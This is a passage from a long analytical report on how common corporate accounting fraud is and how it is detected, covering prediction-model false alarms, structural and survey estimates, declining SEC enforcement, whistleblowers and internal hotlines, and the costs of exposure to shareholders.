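Most companies are honest, so even a modest false-alarm rate adds a lot of them to the total. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 companies are misreporting and that regulators will eventually sanction 78 of them, in line with the observed rate. The true prevalence is 5% and the true sanction probability is 15.6%. The table shows what a researcher would conclude by treating every flagged company as guilty, using a model with an AUC of 0.78. (It assumes that the scores of honest and misreporting firms follow bell curves of the same width.)

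| False-alarm rate | Misreporting firms flagged (of 500) | Honest firms flagged (of 9,500) | Apparent prevalence | Apparent sanction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 95 | 1.5% | 52% |
| 5% | 145 | 475 | 6.2% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 212 | 950 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 299 | 1,900 | 22.0% | 3.5% |

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the apparent figures almost exactly match those of Alawadhi and colleagues, although only one company in twenty is misreporting. Their estimate may still be right, depending on their cut-off and how they allowed for false alarms. A true prevalence of 22.3% would also fit the data, and an AUC of 0.78 is compatible with both rates.

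Researchers could correct the count if they knew s, the share of misreporting firms that the model flags, and a, the share of honest firms that it flags. The share of firms that misreport would then be π = (flagged share − a) ÷ (s − a). But they don't know a, because the unpunished firms with high scores include both honest firms and undetected misreporters, which the exercise is meant to separate. Checking the model against the labels doesn't help, since every undetected misreporter is labeled honest.

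The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because the model is fitted to companies that the SEC chose to pursue. If the SEC prefers large companies and spectacular collapses, small and less dramatic frauds will get low scores and drop out of the count. The source of the cases also matters. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) uses 1,099 hand-collected SEC cases to examine biases in four commonly used databases.

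### Estimating fraud and detection together

Partial-observability models treat the unpunished companies as a mixture from the start. They have one equation for committing fraud and another for being caught:

Fraud happens if βX + u > 0

Fraud comes to light if δZ + v > 0

X stands for whatever tempts or restrains the manager, Z for whatever makes exposure more or less likely, and u and v for chance factors, which may be correlated. A case enters the data only if the manager commits fraud and the fraud is exposed. When u and v are normally distributed, economists call this model a bivariate probit.

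The two equations are hard to tell apart because most things that affect one, such as the number of analysts following a company, also affect the other. In a 2013 paper and earlier joint work, Tracy Yue Wang addressed this by including in the detection equation events that managers could not have foreseen when they decided to cheat, such as an unusual wave of lawsuits in their industry.

Suppose 2% of the companies in an industry normally have an exposed fraud, and an unexpected wave of lawsuits raises this to 3%. The managers had already decided whether to cheat, so the amount of fraud is the same and detection must have become 1.5 times as likely. But detection could have risen from 20% to 30%, with a tenth of companies cheating, or from 60% to 90%, with a thirtieth of them cheating. Which of these the model estimates depends largely on the bell curves it assumes. The Andersen study settled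 the same question by assuming full exposure.

Partial-observability models are therefore better evidence about what makes fraud more common than about how common it is. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, studied companies going public. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when they were extremely optimistic. A single equation would make it hard to tell whether optimism changes the number of frauds or only the number detected. Alawadhi and colleagues also estimated a bivariate probit, but their 22.3% comes from the logistic model.

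Recent theory also separates the manager's choice from the regulator's inspection. In the model of *Everlasting Fraud* (2024), the manager issues a report that may be biased, and the regulator's inspection uncovers fraud with some probability. Regulation reduces fraud but does not eliminate it. In *Fraud Power Laws*, managers also learn about the monitor. A manager who gets away with a small fraud concludes that the monitor is probably weak and tries a larger one. More intensive detection can then increase fraud, because managers find out sooner which monitors are ineffective. If this is right, managers do not face a fixed, known chance of being caught, and a single average detection rate hides much of the variation in that chance.

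### A model of the chief executive's decision

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, started instead from the chief executive's own finances. (GAAP is the US set of accounting rules.) About 4% of the companies listed on the two main US exchanges restate their earnings each year. From that figure alone, the rate of misstatement could be 4% or anything higher.

The chief executive in the model owns shares and can overstate earnings. This keeps the share price too high until the next report, so the executive profits by leaving before then. Past misstatements reverse over time, and the penalty depends on how inaccurate the accounts are when someone detects the problem. Zakolyukina calculated what self-interested executives would do at given detection rates and penalties, simulated the resulting restatements, and looked for the values that best matched real data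 from 2003 to 2010. Because many restatements correct innocent mistakes, the estimation treats serious misstatements, such as those in revenue recognition, as more likely to be intentional.

A chief executive who has begun to misstate revenue has an estimated 2.95% chance of being detected each year, which compounds to 13.91% over five years. A detected executive has a 15% chance of losing the job, and the penalty then averages 8.53% of retirement wealth. Multiplying the five-year chance of detection by these two figures gives an expected loss of about 0.2% of retirement wealth. In the abstract, the 8.53% is the average loss on detection, whether or not the executive loses the job, which would make the expected loss 1.2%. Because the expected loss is small either way, 60% of the chief executives in the model misstate earnings at least once, and between 2% and 22% start in any given year.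 Investors who sell in time also gain little, since the average misstatement inflates the share price by 2.02%.

Figures from two versions of this work are easy to confuse. Zakolyukina's Stanford dissertation, *Measuring intentional manipulation*, estimated the probability of detection at 9%, the executive's loss at 1.5% of wealth and the share of manipulating firms at about 63%. That share is close to the 60% in the other version, but the detection and penalty estimates differ more.

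The 60% also depends on the model's assumption that only the prospect of getting caught restrains executives from misstating earnings. If many real executives refuse on principle, that is part of why restatements are rare, and the model probably underestimates detection and overestimates manipulation by leaving it out. *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?* describes another structural model, with different assumptions, fitted to the pattern of earnings and share prices across companies. It estimates that earnings management is modest.

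### Asking the executives

Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, surveyed finance chiefs, 169 of them at public companies. They estimated that in any given period about 20% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. They thought that 40% of this management understated earnings, often presumably to save some profit for a worse year.

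The 20% does not confirm the prediction model's 22.3%, because the two figures measure different things. Dichev and colleagues asked finance chiefs only about manipulation within the accounting rules, excluding outright fraud, while Alawadhi and colleagues counted misreporting that regulators could punish. The finance chiefs were also guessing about other companies, and only 5.4% of those invited took part.

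Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, instead surveyed nearly a thousand executives about their own companies, all in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American listed companies. When asked directly about 2018 to 2023, 18.0% reported sacrificing long-term value to hit an earnings target, 6.6% reported manipulating accruals (the accounting adjustments that make profit differ from cash flow) and none admitted accounting fraud.

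Other executives took part in a list experiment, which Gies College of Business' *Gies researcher uses novel approach to uncover prevalence of earnings manipulation* (2025) describes. One group saw a few harmless statements, such as having children, and reported only how many were true. A second group saw the same list with a statement about accounting fraud added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of executives for whom the fraud statement was true, without revealing who they were. In this experiment, the share was 12.4%.

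This is valuable because it does not depend on detection, but it is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. For example, with 300 executives in each group and answers that typically vary by 0.8 of a statement, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Only 12.9% of the executives approached responded, and those with something to hide may have been the least willing to respond.

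The 12.4% covers fraud at any time in about five years, whereas the prediction model's 22.3% covers a single average year. If 22.3% of companies are misreporting in the first year and another 7.2% start in each of the next four, 51% will have misreported at some point, assuming none does so twice. Some executives surely lie even in a list experiment, and some don't know what their colleagues did, but a fourfold gap is hard to explain unless the 22.3% includes many companies that did nothing their own executives would call fraud.

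### From one in three to one in thirty

The Andersen estimate is the chance that a fraud comes to light, and the 3.5% is the chance that regulators punish it. That distinction explains surprisingly little of the difference for large companies. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 8% of large companies were committing the kind of misconduct that leads to an AAER. Multiplying this by their detection likelihood of 0.332 recovers the share whose misconduct did lead to one, about 2.7%. Dividing that by their 10.2% prevalence of securities fraud gives a sanction probability of about 26%, which is probably somewhat too high because an AAER can concern an executive alone or a company outside the 10.2%.

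| | Large companies (Dyck and colleagues) | Listed companies (Alawadhi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting in an average year | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Committing a violation that regulators later acted on | 2.7% | 0.78% |
| Implied sanction probability | 26% | 3.5% |

The two sanction probabilities differ by a factor of about 7.5. This is the product of a factor of 3.4 from the lower rate of sanctions among listed companies in general and a factor of 2.2 from the higher estimate of prevalence.

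Company size probably explains most of the first factor. Dyck and colleagues found that large companies were about four times as likely as small ones to have an AAER in the two years after Andersen's collapse. Either the SEC has less reason to pursue small companies, or fewer people notice when they cheat. The period also matters, because the figures for large companies cover 1998 to 2005, when Enron and WorldCom had made accounting cases a priority.

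The higher prevalence has two likely causes. The first is a broader definition of the offence. Regulators could sanction a misstatement that did not cost investors enough to support a $3 million settlement, the test that Dyck and colleagues applied. Donelson et al. (2021), in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*, concluded that settled class actions are a valid proxy for fraud, so the stricter test seems reasonable. The second cause is false alarms, where the model flags companies that did not misreport. If listed companies in general misreported as often as large ones, at 10.2%, regulators would be sanctioning 7.6% of misreporting companies instead of 3.5%.

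For an ordinary listed company that misreports, any estimate of the chance of sanction between 3.5% and about 15% is defensible. The low end is right only if almost every flag in the prediction model is correct, and the high end only if just one company in twenty is misreporting. Model error also affects estimates of how many misstatements are exposed. At Zakolyukina's annual detection rate of 2.95%, only 9% of misstatements lasting 3.1 years would be exposed, compared with a third in the Andersen study, although both figures are about accounts that companies later had to correct.

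### How much the SEC enforces now

The enforcement data behind these estimates predate a steep fall in SEC activity. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions, the fewest since 1991 by Reuters' count, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives 583 actions for fiscal 2024 and 456 for 2025. Orders totaled $8.2 billion in 2024 and $17.9 billion in 2025, but the 2025 total falls to $2.7 billion after the SEC excludes amounts it deemed already satisfied and makes other adjustments.

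Very few of the 348 actions were about the accounts of public companies. The total includes 113 follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend individuals, along with cases about investment advisers and fraudulent share offerings. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reported that only 16 were against public companies or their subsidiaries, down from 56 the year before. Cases alleging faulty reporting or disclosure fell from about 22 (39% of the 56) to 8 (half of the 16). Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, which counts by calendar year, also shows a decline. The SEC started 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years.

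Some of the decline may be temporary. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* notes that the SEC filed 93% of its fiscal 2025 actions against public companies before its leadership changed with the new administration. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) points to a government shutdown of about six weeks and the enforcement director's resignation in March 2026. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* also cites heavy staff losses.

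On 5 August 2026 the SEC announced a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which Timothy Zimmerman will lead (Reuters, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit in Enforcement Division* (2026) describes it as the first unit in the division's modern structure to deal only with accounting and financial reporting fraud. WilmerHale expects a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot anomalies earlier, which would give enforcement staff something like a prediction model.

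The sanction probability can't be calculated from these totals alone, because they count the firms that were punished but not the firms that misreported. They also lag behind the conduct. In its release on fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) said that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results, so the eight reporting cases of 2026 are mostly about older accounts. The totals also exclude 1,095 matters that, according to the same release, the SEC investigated and closed. Presumably some of those companies had done nothing wrong, and others had broken the rules but there wasn't enough evidence for a case.

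If the number of reporting cases stays at eight a year instead of 22 and as many companies misreport as before, a sanction probability of 3.5% falls to 1.3%. If misreporting has also dropped by almost two-thirds, the probability hasn't changed. If managers notice the lighter enforcement and misreport more, the probability falls by a larger percentage than the case count.

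## Whistleblowers: who exposes fraud and what internal hotlines record

The SEC punishes frauds but finds few of them itself. Most large frauds come to light because someone closer to the company, such as an employee, an auditor or a journalist, discovers and reports them. Who these people are helps explain which frauds surface. Companies also keep confidential records of the misconduct their staff report, and these contain far more cases than the public files do.

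### Who exposed the large frauds of 1996 to 2004

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; journal version 2010) traced how each of 216 alleged frauds came to light. They started with 2,171 securities class actions from 1996 to 2004 and kept the 501 against large American companies. They applied the $3 million settlement test and dropped suits that judges had dismissed and suits about the conduct of outsiders such as underwriters. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company had probably settled only to avoid bad publicity.

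For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. In their data, Enron's whistleblower is the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who usually gets the credit. As a check, they looked at share prices around each revelation and found an average fall of 20% over two days, so they had probably identified the right dates.

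In about 30% of the cases, the company revealed the fraud itself, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring. Outsiders or employees exposed the fraud in the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
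| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check company accounts, together exposed fewer than one in five of these frauds. Shareholders, who stood to lose the most, exposed almost none, and banks exposed none. Industry regulators, such as those that oversee medicines or electricity, exposed nearly twice as many as the SEC, because they come across evidence of fraud while inspecting something else. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, because journalists gain much more from exposing a large fraud like Enron's than a minor irregularity at a company few readers have heard of.

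The share of frauds credited to employees is probably too low, because a journalist's scoop may start with a secret tip from inside the company, and Dyck and colleagues credited the newspaper if the article named no source. The share credited to short sellers is the least certain, because they rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against the stock in the three months before the revelation were more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level. Some of those investors may have been following rumours that someone else had started.

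### Money, access and retaliation

Dyck and colleagues also compared ten possible detectors in each case to estimate which characteristics made a detector more likely to expose the fraud. A direct financial reward raised the probability by 23 percentage points, access to inside information by 15 points, and the prospect of a career benefit by 11.5 points. The effect of inside access disappeared when they gave more weight to larger frauds, presumably because outsiders will take the time to investigate a large enough scandal.

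These estimates use fairly crude categories. Only short sellers and health-care employees count as having a financial reward, and only auditors and employees count as having inside access, so the model has few distinct groups to compare.

The comparison between industries is more convincing. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud on the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample studied by Dyck and colleagues collected $46.7 million on average. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries, and the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry characteristics. The percentages correspond to about 7 of 17 cases in health care and 19 of 135 elsewhere, so the gap is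 probably real but its size is uncertain.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the share of fraud that surfaces in other industries. For every 100 frauds that other external detectors exposed, employees exposed about 70 in health care and 16 in other industries. If those other detectors were equally effective everywhere, health-care frauds were 170/116 times as likely to surface. Even if every health-care fraud surfaced, at most 116/170, or 68%, of frauds in other industries did. Including frauds that companies revealed themselves raises this limit to about 76%, if such frauds were equally common in both groups.

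The limit is consistent with the Andersen estimate of one in three but does little to confirm it. With so few health-care cases, the 95% interval for the 0.68 runs from about 0.38 to 0.95. The calculation also assumes that the rewards exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If a journalist or regulator would have exposed the same frauds later, the rewards changed who exposed them but not how much fraud came to light.

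Speaking up hurts the careers of most people who do it. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way and 5% of auditors at large companies generally. Journalists who broke a fraud story, however, were more likely than comparable colleagues to find a better job.

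The people who came forward presumably expected to lose less or gain more by doing so than those who stayed silent. Dyck and colleagues note that many of the employees acted mainly to avoid legal liability for a fraud they were already involved in. Such employees have a reason to report even without a reward, if they think the fraud is likely to come out eventually.

### What companies' own records contain

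*The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) uses confidential investigation records from three Fortune 500 companies, which shared them as part of a benchmarking exercise. The companies averaged about 96,000 employees, and none had recently faced criminal or serious civil sanctions. The records cover complaints to hotlines and cases that staff raised through the legal, compliance or human resources departments. Soltes counted only cases that the companies' own investigators had substantiated.

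In 2017 the companies substantiated an average of 128 cases each, according to the extracts in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. Of these, 18 were bribery, 16 were accounting or financial reporting fraud, and the other 94 included environmental violations, abuse of workers' rights and misconduct in the supply chain. None of the companies appeared that year in the records of the Department of Justice, the SEC or securities lawsuits. They averaged two entries in Violation Tracker, a broad public database of regulatory penalties, so the internal count was 64 times the public one.

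The abstract reports more than two cases of "financial misconduct" per company per week, which is true only if environmental and labour violations count as financial. The 34 cases of bribery and accounting fraud come to about two every three weeks.

Because three companies are a small sample, Soltes checked the result against statistics on 5,779 firms from NAVEX, the largest provider of company hotlines. These firms received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, which would be 1,344 a year for a company with 96,000 employees. About 18.5% of the reports concerned the kind of corporate misconduct Soltes was counting, and companies substantiated half of all reports. Multiplying these figures gives about 124 cases a year, close to the original 128.

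This shows that the three companies are not wildly unusual, but the match is so close partly by luck. The NAVEX calculation covers only hotline reports, while the companies' records also include cases that reached investigators by other routes. If a third of cases did so, the NAVEX figure would imply 186 cases instead of 124. The calculation also assumes that accounting complaints are as likely to prove justified as complaints about harassment or safety, which make up much of the total.

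The cases that hotlines record may not be corporate fraud as investors or prosecutors understand it. A hotline can record as corruption both a salesperson's bribe to an official, which wins business for the company, and a purchasing manager's kickback from a supplier, which makes the company pay too much. A local manager who invents sales to earn a bonus is deceiving head office. The invented sales end up in the published accounts, but at a company with 96,000 employees they will usually be too small to matter to investors.

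The 34 cases therefore cannot serve as a count of hidden securities fraud. Soltes puts a public company's yearly chance of facing criminal sanctions from the Department of Justice at 0.5%, and its chance of facing an SEC civil action over its accounts at 1.1%. Dividing their sum by 34 suggests that about one internal case in 2,100 leads to a public sanction. But a single SEC action can cover years of misconduct by dozens of people, and the SEC might never pursue a case of one employee's false invoices. It would be more useful to know how many of the 34 cases a regulator would have pursued if it had seen the file.

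Hotline records are a weak source on frauds by senior management. Reports go to people who work for the company, so employees who suspect the chief executive have good reason to go elsewhere or keep quiet. *Paper Versus Practice* cites an SEC figure that 83% of those who took allegations to the SEC had first raised them internally. In most cases that reach the SEC, therefore, internal reporting had failed or the employee thought it had.

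Employees report more when they trust the hotline, so a long list of complaints does not mean that a company is especially dishonest, and a company with no complaints may have a hotline that nobody answers. Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, notes that the Department of Justice hired a specialist to judge whether compliance programmes work, a tacit admission that some do not work in practice. NAVEX (2026) reports that the median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days and that complaints increased, which could reflect more misconduct, more willingness to report it, or both.

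The best-known survey in this area, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 study, covers only frauds against employers. It includes more than 2,400 cases in 143 countries, and 90% of the cases involved theft of the organisation's own resources, according to Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

### From tips to hidden fraud

If researchers knew how likely a fraud was to produce a useful tip, they could work backwards from the tips to the number of frauds. The relationship is

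Confirmed frauds = F × K × D × B

F is the number of frauds that exist. K is the chance that someone who might report a fraud knows about it, D is the chance that at least one such person dares to report it, and B is the chance that the authorities believe the report and act on it. Suppose F is 1,000, K is 80%, D is 25% and B is 50%. Then 100 frauds are confirmed, and a researcher who knew K, D and B could recover F by dividing 100 by their product, 0.1. In practice, K, D and B are almost as hard to observe as the frauds are.

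They also vary a great deal between frauds. If n people know about a scheme and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

D = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows about a scheme independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, a scheme known to three people has a 9% chance of producing at least one report, one known to ten has a 26% chance, and one known to fifty has a 78% chance. Frauds that need the cooperation of a whole sales department are therefore much more likely to surface than those that two executives can carry out alone. A study of exposed frauds will contain too many schemes that involve many people, and the average size, duration and cost of the frauds it covers may be quite different from those of frauds that stay hidden.

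Real employees do not decide independently whether to report fraud. If the company fires the first person who complains, the other 49 will notice, and the chance of a second report may fall close to zero. Once an investigation begins, reports can become more likely because staying silent is riskier for everyone involved. A large conspiracy therefore probably takes longer to leak than the formula predicts, but collapses faster after the first leak.

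Whether people believe a report depends partly on who makes it. Even substantive complaints can fail, as those about Madoff did, and a disgruntled former employee with no documents may be right and still have no effect.

### Rewards, protection and deterrence

Rewards and legal protection make employees more likely to report fraud, and the prospect of a report might deter managers from committing it. The number of exposed frauds does not measure this deterrent effect. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds and 30% of them surface, or 300 cases. A new reward raises that share to 40% and deters a quarter of the frauds. Now 300 of the remaining 750 frauds surface, so the number of cases is unchanged even though the policy worked.

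The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave corporate whistleblowers more protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees responded by exposing more fraud. They compared who exposed frauds before and after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and the share exposed by the SEC rose from 5% to 10%.

This is weak evidence against protection, because the shares must add up to 100%. If auditors had exposed enough additional frauds to raise their share to 24%, and everyone else had exposed as many as before, an employee share of 17% would have fallen to 14%. Employees might therefore have exposed slightly more frauds than before without their share rising. The data also stop in 2004, before many employees could have learned of their new rights or seen a court uphold them. And the comparison covers only exposed frauds, so it would miss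 any that protection deterred.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by offering money. The SEC must now pay people who voluntarily provide original information between 10% and 30% of what it collects, if the information leads to successful enforcement with sanctions of more than $1 million. The awards cover false accounts as well as frauds on the government, so in principle they extend something like the health-care incentive to the whole stock market.

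The deterrent effect of the 2010 whistleblower reward law is hard to measure because the law applied to every listed company at once, shortly after a financial crisis and alongside many other reforms. Any fall in misreporting after 2010 could have had several causes. Changes in state law are more useful because states act at different times, so researchers can compare companies in a state that strengthened its whistleblower protection or rewards with similar companies elsewhere. If misreporting falls from 10% to 8% where the law changed and from 10% to 9% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point.

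State comparisons have problems too. Large companies employ people in many states, so one state's law may affect companies that the study treats as unaffected, which makes the law's effect look smaller. States may also tighten their laws just after a local scandal, when companies there would have become more careful anyway, which makes the effect look larger.

The other difficulty is finding a measure of fraud that does not depend on anyone reporting it. Scores from prediction models meet this requirement, but false alarms dilute the result. For example, if 5% of companies misreport, a model that flags 60% of misreporting companies and 20% of honest ones flags 22% of all companies. If a reward then cuts misreporting by a fifth, to 4%, the model flags 21.6%. The number of flagged companies falls by less than 2%, which a study could easily miss or dismiss as trivial, even though the reward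 prevented one fraud in five.

Companies can also respond by making it harder to report. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists 11 enforcement actions that year against firms and individuals for obstructing whistleblowers, more than in any earlier year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that the SEC said had impeded hundreds of clients from reporting possible violations. The count covers only obstruction that the SEC noticed, so it is unlikely to include employers who informally let staff know that complainers do not get promoted.

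### The SEC programme in numbers

The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). It made 48 awards worth about $60 million in 2025 and 47 worth more than $255 million in 2024. The average award was therefore about $5.4 million in 2024, $1.3 million in 2025 and $2.4 million in 2026. A few very large payments drive these averages, such as the roughly $98 million that two people shared in 2024 for information on a single case.

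Awards went up in 2026 even though the SEC brought fewer enforcement actions, because it pays only after a case has ended and it has collected the money. The 65 awards mostly came from investigations in earlier years, so the fall in enforcement since 2024 may reduce awards for some time.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives about 27,000 whistleblower tips for that year. About 12,000 of them came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Orrick (2026) gives a total of 53,753 for the same year, but this covers all tips, complaints and referrals, including those from people outside the whistleblower programme.

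The average reward for a tip is small. The $60 million awarded in 2025 comes to $4,000 for each of the 15,000 tips that didn't come from the two prolific senders. Many tips are vague or mistaken, so an employee with documents and first-hand knowledge has a much better chance of an award, but also has more to lose. If reporting has an 80% chance of costing someone $1 million in lifetime earnings, they would need about a one in three chance of an average 2026 award to offset the expected loss.

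A rise in whistleblower tips is poor evidence of rising corporate crime, because the number of tips also depends on publicity and the size of the rewards, and two people can account for 44% of a year's total. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* uses whistleblower complaints to the SEC as a proxy for corporate crime, alongside banks' reports of suspicious activity and consumers' complaints about financial companies. All three increased over the decade it covers. The paper's use of alternatives to enforcement statistics is reasonable, since those statistics depend on budgets and political priorities, but the whistleblower complaints are a weak substitute.

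Dividing tips by frauds to get a detection likelihood works even less well. In 2025, whistleblowers classified about 11% of tips, or roughly 3,000, as concerning corporate disclosures and financial statements. If there were 8,000 listed companies and 22.3% of them were misreporting, as the prediction model of Alawadhi and colleagues implies, that would be about 1,800 companies. Dividing 3,000 tips by 1,800 companies gives a detection likelihood of about 170%, which is impossible.

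Several people may report the same fraud, and others report conduct that turns out to be legal. Most of the remaining tips concern market manipulation, fraudulent share offerings and crypto assets, where the suspect is often not a listed company. A tip can also arrive after the fraud is known. Of the 47 people who received awards in 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had contributed to one already under way.

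To estimate the likelihood of detection from tips, the SEC would have to group them by company, discard those its staff could not substantiate, and remove frauds it already knew about. That would give the number of frauds that whistleblowers had exposed. It would still leave out the frauds nobody reported, whose number the Andersen experiment and the prediction models were meant to estimate.

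## False accounts: what executives gain and what shareholders lose

Most of the gains from false accounts come from investors who buy the shares at an inflated price, because falsifying accounts doesn't bring a company customers or cut its costs. The executives who falsify the accounts are often among the sellers. Shareholders who keep their shares usually end up worse off once the fraud is exposed.

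### What exposure costs the owners

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff and colleagues measured how far share prices fell at firms that the SEC or the Department of Justice pursued over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. For each day with news about a case, they subtracted the market's return from the firm's, then added up the differences. The first sign of trouble, such as an admission of irregularities, cost firms an average of 25% of their value in a day. Shares typically fell another 14% on news of an investigation, and by smaller amounts on later announcements about charges and lawsuits. In total, the 384 firms with complete data lost an average of 38%, and the median firm lost 30%.

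Karpoff and colleagues split shareholders' loss into the correction of false figures, legal penalties and reputational loss. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, and investors value companies in its industry at 1.5 times their assets, so it is worth $150 million. If it invents another $10 million of assets, its value rises to $165 million, and the correction removes the extra $15 million when the fraud is exposed. Karpoff and colleagues estimated the correction by multiplying the largest write-off each firm made between the end of the fraud and the end of the case by the industry's usual ratio of market value to book value. They subtracted the correction, fines and class-action settlements from the total loss, and treated the rest as reputational loss.

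| Part of the loss | Total for 384 firms | Share | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of false figures | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Legal penalties | $13.6 billion | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |
| All | $152.5 billion | 100% | $4.08 |

A firm that inflates its value by a dollar loses that dollar when the fraud is exposed, plus about $3.08 more. For the 194 firms that survived until their cases ended, the reputational loss was even higher, at $3.83 per dollar. Regulatory fines accounted for little of these losses, since regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms they pursued, and the median fine was $890,000.

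Firms that spent money on research or had heavy debts, and so depended more on the trust of customers and lenders, suffered larger reputational losses. Earlier research that Karpoff and colleagues cite found little or no reputational loss after environmental violations, presumably because the victims of pollution are rarely the polluter's customers. Bribery also does little damage to a firm's reputation.

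The method's weakness is that it counts any loss it cannot explain as lost reputation. Suppose investors believe that a company earns $11 million a year and is growing fast, so they value it at 25 times its earnings, or $275 million. In fact it earns $10 million and is growing no faster than the rest of its industry, which investors value at 15 times earnings, so it is worth $150 million. When the truth comes out, its value falls by $125 million. A calculation that uses the industry's usual multiple attributes only $15 million of this to the overstated earnings. It counts the other $110 million as lost reputation, even if every customer and lender stays.

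Karpoff and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. When they raised the multiple by 50%, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. The reputational loss would disappear only if the false figures accounted for 3.7 times as much of the fall as the researchers estimated, which is possible for one fast-growing company but hard to believe for all 384.

Other choices probably make their estimate of the reputational loss too low. A large write-off may include ordinary restructuring costs unrelated to the fraud. When they repeated the calculation for 47 of the later cases, using the earnings that firms had restated, the reputational share rose from 47% to 72%. About half of the 384 firms also failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the estimate leaves out any later losses. Reputation probably accounts for between half and three-quarters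 of the fall at firms that the authorities pursue. Those are among the worst cases, so a milder fraud discovered without official action is likely to cost less.

### When the owners gain too

Existing owners can profit from false accounts if the company itself sells something at the inflated price. If it issues new shares, for example, the buyers overpay, and the money goes into a company that the existing owners still mostly own. Suppose the accounts inflate the company's value by $1 and the new shares make up a fraction s of the enlarged company. The buyers overpay by s dollars. If the authorities act, the existing owners bear their share, 1 − s, of the further $3.08 loss. With p as the chance of that happening, the fraud pays them if

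s > p × 3.08 × (1 − s)

For the fraud to be profitable, the company has to sell a little under 10% of itself at the 3.5% sanction probability from the prediction model, or about 45% at the 26% implied by the figures for large companies. Few established companies sell close to half of themselves at once, but a young company raising money every year might easily reach 10%. This calculation leaves out the smaller losses from frauds that surface without a sanction. Including them would raise the break-even points.

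Lenders also charge less when reported profits are higher. *Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) fits a model of this to American public companies from 2003 to 2019. It estimates that each extra percentage point of reported profitability cuts the cost of outside finance by about 1.8%, so raising $100 would cost $9.82 instead of $10. A firm that misreports has a 2.1% chance of being caught each year. If caught, it pays a fine averaging 1.2% of its assets, and its finance costs rise only slightly. The main penalty is that it has to report honestly for about three years.

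In this model, a complete ban on misreporting would lower the average value of a company to its shareholders by 3.1% and its investment rate by 7.5%. Shareholders gain from misreporting at the expense of the lenders and new investors who accept worse terms than they would if they knew the truth. The 3.1% is a one-off difference in value, worth roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year at a discount rate of 8%.

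This is the best evidence that false accounts can benefit the firm, but the result depends on firms losing little when they are exposed. The model leaves out the loss of customers, and the facts used to fit it include investment and financing after a firm is caught, but apparently not the fall in its share price. About 1% of the observations in the data involve an intentional restatement. If 1% of firms were exposed each year and each lost a quarter of its value, the average loss would be 0.25% a year, enough to cancel the whole gain.

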